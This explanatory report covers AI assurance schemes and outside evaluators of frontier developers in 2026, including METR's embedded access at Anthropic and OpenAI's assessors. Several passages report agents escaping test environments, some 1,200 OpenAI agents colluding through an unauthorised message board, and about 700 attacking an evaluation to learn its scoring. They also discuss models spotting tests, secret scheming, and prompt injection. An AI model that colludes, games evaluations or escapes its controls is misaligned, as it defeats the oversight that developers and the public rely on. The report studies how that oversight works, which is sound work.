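IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, and the organisers wanted to learn about testing methods. But it meant that, although the public learned a good deal about how to test an AI application, it learned almost nothing about whether the 17 applications in the pilot were any good.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, also asks participants to publish their methods and difficulties but not their results (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*). A company with a bad result can therefore decide privately what to do about it. Singapore's regulators may observe unless a participant refuses, and taking part gives no assurance that the application complies with the law. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according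 to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13.

### Accrediting the testers

Participants in the pilot wanted any two testers to reach the same result when examining the same system, and many wanted a way to recognise competent testers. Singapore has since proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

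In October 2026 the foundation launched an accreditation programme for testers. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the first five firms to qualify were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which had been testers in the pilot. The foundation accredits each firm for specific kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to test a chatbot for harmful content isn't automatically accredited to test a hiring tool for bias.

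Accreditation by the AI Verify Foundation is free and lasts a year. The criteria in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical competence, track record, finances, capacity, scope of business and a commitment to do business in Singapore. They don't include independence from the client, which is surprising because accreditation normally covers impartiality as well as competence. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it both assesses firms and promotes their industry. It warns buyers that a test covers only the agreed risks and the system as it was when tested.

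### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It is a standard for management systems, so a certificate doesn't show that any model is safe.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether the system works in practice. If the vendor sells a CV-screening tool, the auditor might ask who approves each new version, how staff assess the tool's effects on applicants and what managers did about last year's complaints. The auditor doesn't have to run the tool. A vendor that fails must fix the problems before it can be certified. Certificates last three years, subject to annual checks.

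Suppose one vendor accepts a gap of half a point between men's and women's scores, and another accepts a gap of three points. Both could have sound procedures for setting, recording and reviewing those limits, and both could be certified. A bank that saw only the certificates could not tell the tools apart.

The certificate is still useful because a vendor with no procedure for handling complaints is less likely to discover a fault, whatever its last test showed. ISO/IEC 42001 also divides responsibilities more clearly than most AI schemes. Standards bodies write the rules, a certification body audits the company, and a national body accredits the certification body.

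This system is still new for AI. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, granted its first to BSI, the British standards and certification organisation. BSI now also has accreditation from ANAB and RvA, the Dutch body.

In August 2026, UKAS extended the system to individuals by accrediting the training and certification company PECB to certify people who audit or implement ISO/IEC 42001 systems (PECB, 2026). "ISO 42001 certified" can therefore describe an organisation or a person, but not a product.

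### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out tasks for their users), comes much closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps the company fill them, and then tests the agent with simulated attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside audit firm collects evidence about the company's policies and operations and writes the report. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February,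 and BSI now does this work too.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but the company must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The quarterly testing is AIUC-1's main advantage over an annual audit. If a vendor replaces the model behind its agent a month after certification, an annual audit might not detect the change for another eleven months, while a quarterly test should detect it within two. But a vendor that updates its agent every week still releases about 13 versions between tests.

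AIUC presents the scheme as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". A SOC 2 examination assesses the controls a service provider uses to protect its customers' systems and data, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period, not just on one day. It might show that the vendor of an AI agent promptly removes former employees' access, but it wouldn't cover whether a malicious email could trick the agent into sending out customer records.

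In 2026 companies began to hold AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, added AIUC-1 in May to its existing SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Together they cover the company's general controls, its management of AI and its agents' behaviour, but the examinations are still separate. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 frameworks coexist, so a buyer can't assume that the SOC 2 auditor has examined the agent or that AIUC's tests cover the whole business.

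Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, who wants to be hired again.

His most serious concern is how many roles AIUC plays. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed. That argument is reasonable for losses the policies cover, but weaker for harm to people who can't claim, such as a job applicant who never learns that an agent rejected her by mistake.

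The accounting firm KPMG, a certificate holder, reports that more than 250 security leaders from large US companies belong to AIUC-1's consortium. These leaders influence what their employers buy, so their involvement matters more to vendors than most endorsements would. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

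### The Hiroshima code's reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting framework in which developers answer questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers without verifying them.

Twenty organisations in ten countries tested the reporting framework's questions between July and September 2024. The OECD kept their responses confidential to encourage candour, according to *Towards a Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). In the full version, companies answer in public and should leave out anything commercially sensitive. The published answers therefore lack some of the details an assessor would most want to see.

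The answers are also hard to compare. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants have asked for clearer guidance and drop-down menus to make the answers more consistent. A menu would make it easier to see which companies claim to use outside testers, but not whether the testing was done well.

This exercise has no pass mark and no assessor, so nobody can fail it. Publication still has some value, because a journalist, a former employee or a regulator can later compare a developer's public description of its testing with the facts. They can't do that with a promise the developer never explained. The framework produces claims that independent assurance can examine, but it doesn't include that examination.

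### The UK's attempt to build a market

The UK government has gone further than most in treating AI assurance as an industry that needs to grow. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 employees. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) forecast that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

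Reaching £18.8 billion, more than 18 times the 2024 total, would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Forecasts this far ahead are mostly guesswork, and the official announcement of a later initiative contained two that disagree. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeated the £18.8 billion figure but also quoted an executive at the trade association techUK who expected six-fold growth over the next decade. Market size is also a poor measure of independent checking, because the government says third-party assessors make up a relatively small part of the market.

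The roadmap names four obstacles to third-party assurance:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assessors from bad ones. In September 2025 no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, and technical standards were still developing. The government also cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
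- **Skills.** An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, standards and the industry that uses the system. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because existing courses are expensive or not practical enough.
- **Access to information.** Clients worry about revealing trade secrets, and some haven't kept the records that an assessor needs. They may also hand over too much, creating new security risks.
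- **Innovation.** New AI systems need new tests, but assessors often can't see how developers build the systems, and investors have little incentive to fund the research.

The government considered supporting three ways to improve quality: professional certification or registration for individual assessors, certification of the processes they use, and accreditation of whole firms. It excluded certification of AI products from the exercise.

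It preferred to start with individuals, because it thought the market was too immature to certify processes or accredit firms. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, requires agreement on how to do one properly, and a certificate might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, it takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided that it costs too much. AI assessors also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method might cover only a fraction of the job. Accrediting firms was similarly difficult, because there were few standards to accredit them against and their services varied widely.

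Certifying people avoids some of these disputes because it can recognise broad skills before experts agree on every test. But it gives a buyer less specific information. A well-qualified auditor can still do a poor assessment if the client allows only three days and withholds the training data. The government also accepted that a profession needs courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet, and that it would be premature to set up a regulator for it.

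Singapore faced much the same problem as the UK, but made accreditation manageable by recognising firms only for particular kinds of test. It had accredited five firms 13 months after the UK judged the market unready. It is too early to know whether those five do better work than their competitors.

The UK's chosen route began with a consortium, launched in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. They are to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills assessors need and map the information each kind of assessment requires. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. techUK's *One year on* reported that all three tasks were still under way a year after the roadmap.

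Some members have an interest in the outcome, since BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and BSI sells certification. But they would be hard to leave out because they know how to run such schemes. The government has separately set aside £11 million for research into new assurance methods and plans a first round of applications for spring 2026.

### Why few companies buy assurance

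All these efforts concentrate on supply, but trained assessors also need clients. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand, which remains well below what the benefits of assurance would justify. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Where no law requires an assessment, demand depends on liability and market expectations, which are often weak.

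To see how market expectations work, suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool has 200 potential customers a year and makes £10,000 on each sale. An outside assessment would cost £40,000. A good report would make customers who care about assurance ten percentage points more likely to buy and have no effect on the rest.

| Customers who care | Extra sales | Extra profit before the fee | Gain or loss after the fee |
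|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | £20,000 | −£20,000 |
| 20% | 4 | £40,000 | £0 |
| 40% | 8 | £80,000 | £40,000 |

The vendor has a commercial reason to pay for an assessment only if more than a fifth of its customers care about it. This calculation leaves out the applicants who would benefit from a fairer tool, because they don't buy it. As long as few vendors have been assessed, customers can't infer much from a missing assessment, so a vendor with a bad tool can go without one and lose little business. A law changes this by making every vendor pay for an assessment, including those whose customers don't ask for one.

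Partnership on AI expects demand for assurance to grow as people learn more about AI's risks and as assessors get better. But assessors improve through paid work, which customers are reluctant to buy until the assessors have improved. Partnership on AI thinks that insurance could eventually help, but that insurers need better assurance before they can do much to promote it.

Another deterrent is that a company seeking an assessment may have to open its systems and documents to outsiders. Partnership on AI suggests that pressure from buyers and the public could persuade companies to allow this access, but that governments may have to intervene more directly.

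Singapore's experience is consistent with weak demand. The foundation matched companies with testers for free, some testers charged nothing, and the sandbox planned to subsidise fees. Even so, it had reached only 30 applications after 15 months, although it was partly selecting cases that would teach it something new. AIUC-1 is more encouraging, because large customers already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports and could ask for an AIUC-1 certificate too. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to get one. But those buyers care most about risks to themselves, such as leaked data, so market demand is likely to produce more security testing than checks on how a system treats the public.

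### The schemes against the assurance chain

The table leaves out SOC 2, which isn't specific to AI, and the UK consortium, which doesn't yet certify anyone.

| | AI Verify toolkit | Singapore pilot and sandbox | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Hiroshima reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company follows 11 principles | The application handles chosen risks | The organisation manages AI properly | The agent has working safeguards | The developer applies the G7 code |
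| Criteria | Process checks, no pass mark | Chosen for each application | International standard | AIUC's own standard | Questions, no pass mark |
| Access to evidence | Up to the company | Negotiated with the tester | Documents, staff and records | Documents and tests of the agent | None |
| Independent judgement | Optional | Testing firm | Accredited certification body | Audit firm, and AIUC, which also sells insurance | None |
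| What outsiders see | Whatever the company shares | Methods, not results | Certificate | Certificate, and a report if the vendor shares it | The developer's answers |
| Who can act on it | Mainly the company | The company that had the test | Buyers | Buyers and AIUC as insurer | Anyone, at their own risk |

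## Outside evaluators at the leading AI developers

Toolkits and certificates mostly suit products that businesses buy. The developers of the most capable models rely more on a few specialist evaluators, who until recently often saw a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI has arranged outside tests before release since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception and offensive hacking. In 2026, after models from several developers had broken out of their test environments, two of the companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices.

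### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies also made a joint promise, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

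The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets any faults fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
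4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The third layer is an advance on the 2023 White House commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring compliance. But its wording is narrow. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The accord doesn't require the evaluator to judge whether those controls are sufficient. If a developer intends its monitoring software to read one in every hundred of its agents' sessions, the evaluator could confirm that it does and issue a clean report, although nobody looks at the other 99.

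It also leaves a company largely free to decide who audits it and how to use the audit. A developer could hire a firm that helped to design its controls, limit the review to one model and one kind of risk, and show the report only to a few directors. None of this would clearly break the accord, which doesn't define independence, set a minimum scope or require publication. The four layers contain no date either, although Stan reported that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. A company whose directors ignored the report would be breaking its promise to fix the problems, but the accord provides no penalty.

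The fourth layer depends on how independent a company's directors are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Speed is the main argument for this approach. The companies signed about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and even California's SB 53 took longer to become law.

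Amodei signed too, but told reporters the accord was only "a start". The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

Critics focus on who controls the checking. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), published by Brookings, that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Avani Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for *Fortune*, that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the assessors' own work. The omissions she points to are real, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules.

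Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their later programmes for outside evaluators to the accord. However, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had each promised something stronger earlier in September, so the accord may have made little difference at those two companies. Leading Meta, xAI or Nvidia to admit evaluators on similar terms would be a more impressive result.

### What METR could learn about the Hugging Face attack

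The attack that led to these promises also tested what an outside body can find out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, though the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

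Outsiders could hardly have obtained this valuable information without OpenAI's records. It also affects what the company should do next, because better protection for the answers, for example, wouldn't remove an agent's reason to investigate the scoring. But transcripts are stronger evidence of what agents did than of why, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

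METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the agents' transcripts couldn't show what OpenAI's managers had known. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public heard about this from the newspaper rather than from an assessor.

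Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an ordinary test of the final version before release could not have prevented the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, also points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. It adds the familiar objections that testing a model reveals little about the company's procedures, and that the model may recognise the test.

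Apollo wanted this work and soon got some of it at OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. But the point about internal use is hard to dispute in this case, because the agents did their damage during a test.

### METR's access at Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Gyges quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

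Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The company also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

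METR had already started work by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In length and access, this was probably closest to the second of the four AI Assurance Levels.

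METR published two reports on 5 November, a week after the work ended. One was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear instructions at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

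The estimate is uncertain despite the access. It rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain too.

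The other report shows more clearly what an outsider with access can add. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and had given METR a private version. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

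Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but 1.97 and 1.2 are both less than two, and readers could not tell which was closer to Anthropic's own estimate. Researchers using only public documents could not have found this problem, because they would have had nothing to compare the statement with.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR was able to publish this disagreement, which is good evidence that Anthropic's lack of a veto over publication matters in practice.

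The redactions are a more serious limitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. EconoTimes describes this power more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

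METR had the right to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

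METR's earlier work was easier for readers to check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Deeper access lets an evaluator answer harder questions but also exposes it to more trade secrets. The public may then get better conclusions with less of the supporting evidence, and has to rely more on the evaluator's judgement.

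Before these reports appeared, Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. He considers it too small and too close to the company socially, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The November reports weaken the strongest form of this criticism, because METR contradicted its host on a sensitive subject. The objection about size still applies, since two and a half people can examine one important question in eleven weeks but can't monitor a whole frontier developer.

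### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The programme that followed two months later was more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering its own subject.

Apollo has the broadest task, which is to assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

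- Training did not encourage models to do this.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them into doing it.
- They have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained using rewards. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities within that run. This is welcome because METR's investigation in August had to leave out training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring systems.

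Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire studies how models process information internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Much of it probably isn't assurance under the accountants' rule that assurance needs an intended user besides the company itself.

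The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Anthropic's risk reports and the speed of its research | The four claims | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
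| Access | Close to that of the company's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
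| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| May the assessor explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

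Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

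OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to go through a process that starts by telling the employer. Under these terms, the assessors would probably struggle to discover something like the ignored warnings that *The New York Times* reported.

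The rule about staff remarks has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the records are unclear, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the evaluation's conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

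The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken and a published rumour might do unfair damage. But OpenAI is confirming or denying evidence about itself.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and in its argument about early testing, Apollo identifies these models as a neglected source of risk. Transluce can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This fits the accord's fourth layer well, but it doesn't help outsiders.

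Even small redactions can remove useful evidence. In a review of OpenAI's safety testing for an earlier model, METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to delete a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations. METR kept its conclusions, but readers lost a way to judge whether its advice had made a difference.

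Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly meets its promise under the accord but not Altman's earlier promise. The terms support him on both points. They also show that the accord demands little, since four assessors with narrow tasks may be more than it requires.

Even with full access, the assessors would be limited by the science of testing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that talk of verifying and auditing has got ahead of that science. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo's four claims are a real improvement on the usual safety claims, because each could turn out to be false. But a test that provokes no bad behaviour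 will be hard to interpret if the model can tell that Apollo is testing it.

### Federal testing before release

The US government has its own voluntary arrangement, which began with the executive order of 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days to review a new model before release. Trump delayed signing after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

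Goryachev reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that officials went over the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The threshold at which a model counts as advanced enough for government testing is classified.

The government has good reasons to do this work itself. Its specialists may know about weapons or attacks on computer networks that it could never describe to a private evaluator, and they don't depend on developers for future business. It also makes sense to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

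The government didn't publish the framework's general terms either. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked him to release them. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for national security, but argued that the public was entitled to know the standards, requirements and structure of the process. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers, and said Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

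The letter goes too far when it suggests that the framework would let the government keep a model from the public, because the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. But the objection to secrecy is strong. If a developer announces that the government tested its model, outsiders can't tell what the officials looked for, whether the model did well, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. They can't conclude anything if there is no announcement either, because they don't know which models the framework covers.

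### Who could end each arrangement

| | Accord's third layer | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | METR's August investigation | Federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The controls work as intended | Statements in Anthropic's risk report | Apollo's four claims, and narrower questions for the others | None, since it was an open inquiry | None made public |
| Criteria | The company's own intentions | Anthropic's thresholds and METR's judgement | Mostly the assessors' judgement | METR's judgement | Confidential |
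| Access to evidence | Up to the company | Wide | Selected | Transcripts, but nothing on training | The model before release |
| Independent judgement | An assessor the company chooses | METR | The four assessors | METR | Officials |
| What outsiders see | Whatever the company releases | Conclusions and some evidence | Reports, after redaction | A report | Very little |
| Who can act on it | The board committee | Anthropic, and anyone who trusts METR | OpenAI and its safety committee, then readers | OpenAI, regulators and the public | The developer |
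| Who could end it | Each company | Anthropic or METR | OpenAI or the assessor | Already finished | The president, or a developer by declining |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to completing the chain. It includes a specific claim, wide access and an outsider free to disagree in public. Readers have also responded to it. NPR reports that METR's findings raised concern among researchers and that some people in the field are calling for new regulation. The main weakness is that readers can't see some of the evidence.

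Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but not quietly, because Amodei made the pledge in public and METR would presumably announce the loss. This would hurt the company's reputation, but reputational damage has been a weak penalty for other broken promises.

OpenAI could stop working with Transluce and Apollo without expelling them, by declining to renew their pilots, which last six weeks and four months respectively. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, although Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused.

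The federal framework depends on the White House as well as the developers. Trump abolished an earlier system of safety review 17 months before he signed the June order, and he or a successor could cancel this one in the same way.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore has an important limit. A statute gives bank examiners their authority, specifies what a bank must hand over, and lets the regulator act on what they find, and the bank can't dismiss them if it dislikes their findings.

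## Whether assessors can be believed

A company usually pays its AI assessor, sets the scope of the work and decides what the assessor may see. If it dislikes the findings, it can usually hire a different assessor next time. These powers are the main reason to doubt outside assurance, and they can distort an assessment even if nobody is dishonest.

Suppose the vendor of a CV-screening tool asks three firms for quotes. One proposes to test the tool on senior jobs, where the vendor suspects a problem, so the vendor picks another firm, limits the work to junior jobs and withholds its records of past complaints. Even if the chosen firm tests carefully, reports accurately and states the scope, the bank will be reading the most flattering honest report available. If the firm also wants next year's contract, it has a reason to settle doubtful results in the vendor's favour.

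In *Going pro?*, a paper on turning AI assurance into a profession, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a stricter definition of "third party" that reflects this concern. They class an assessor under contract to the company being reviewed as a second party. By that definition, much of what the industry sells as third-party assurance is second-party, although they admit that the line is often hard to draw.

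The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from other industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

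Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of reforms:

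- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

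The team also had the colleges re-check some plants audited under the usual system, without telling the auditors in advance. Under that system, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which a plant would appear compliant without attracting attention.

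| Plants with particle readings just under the limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

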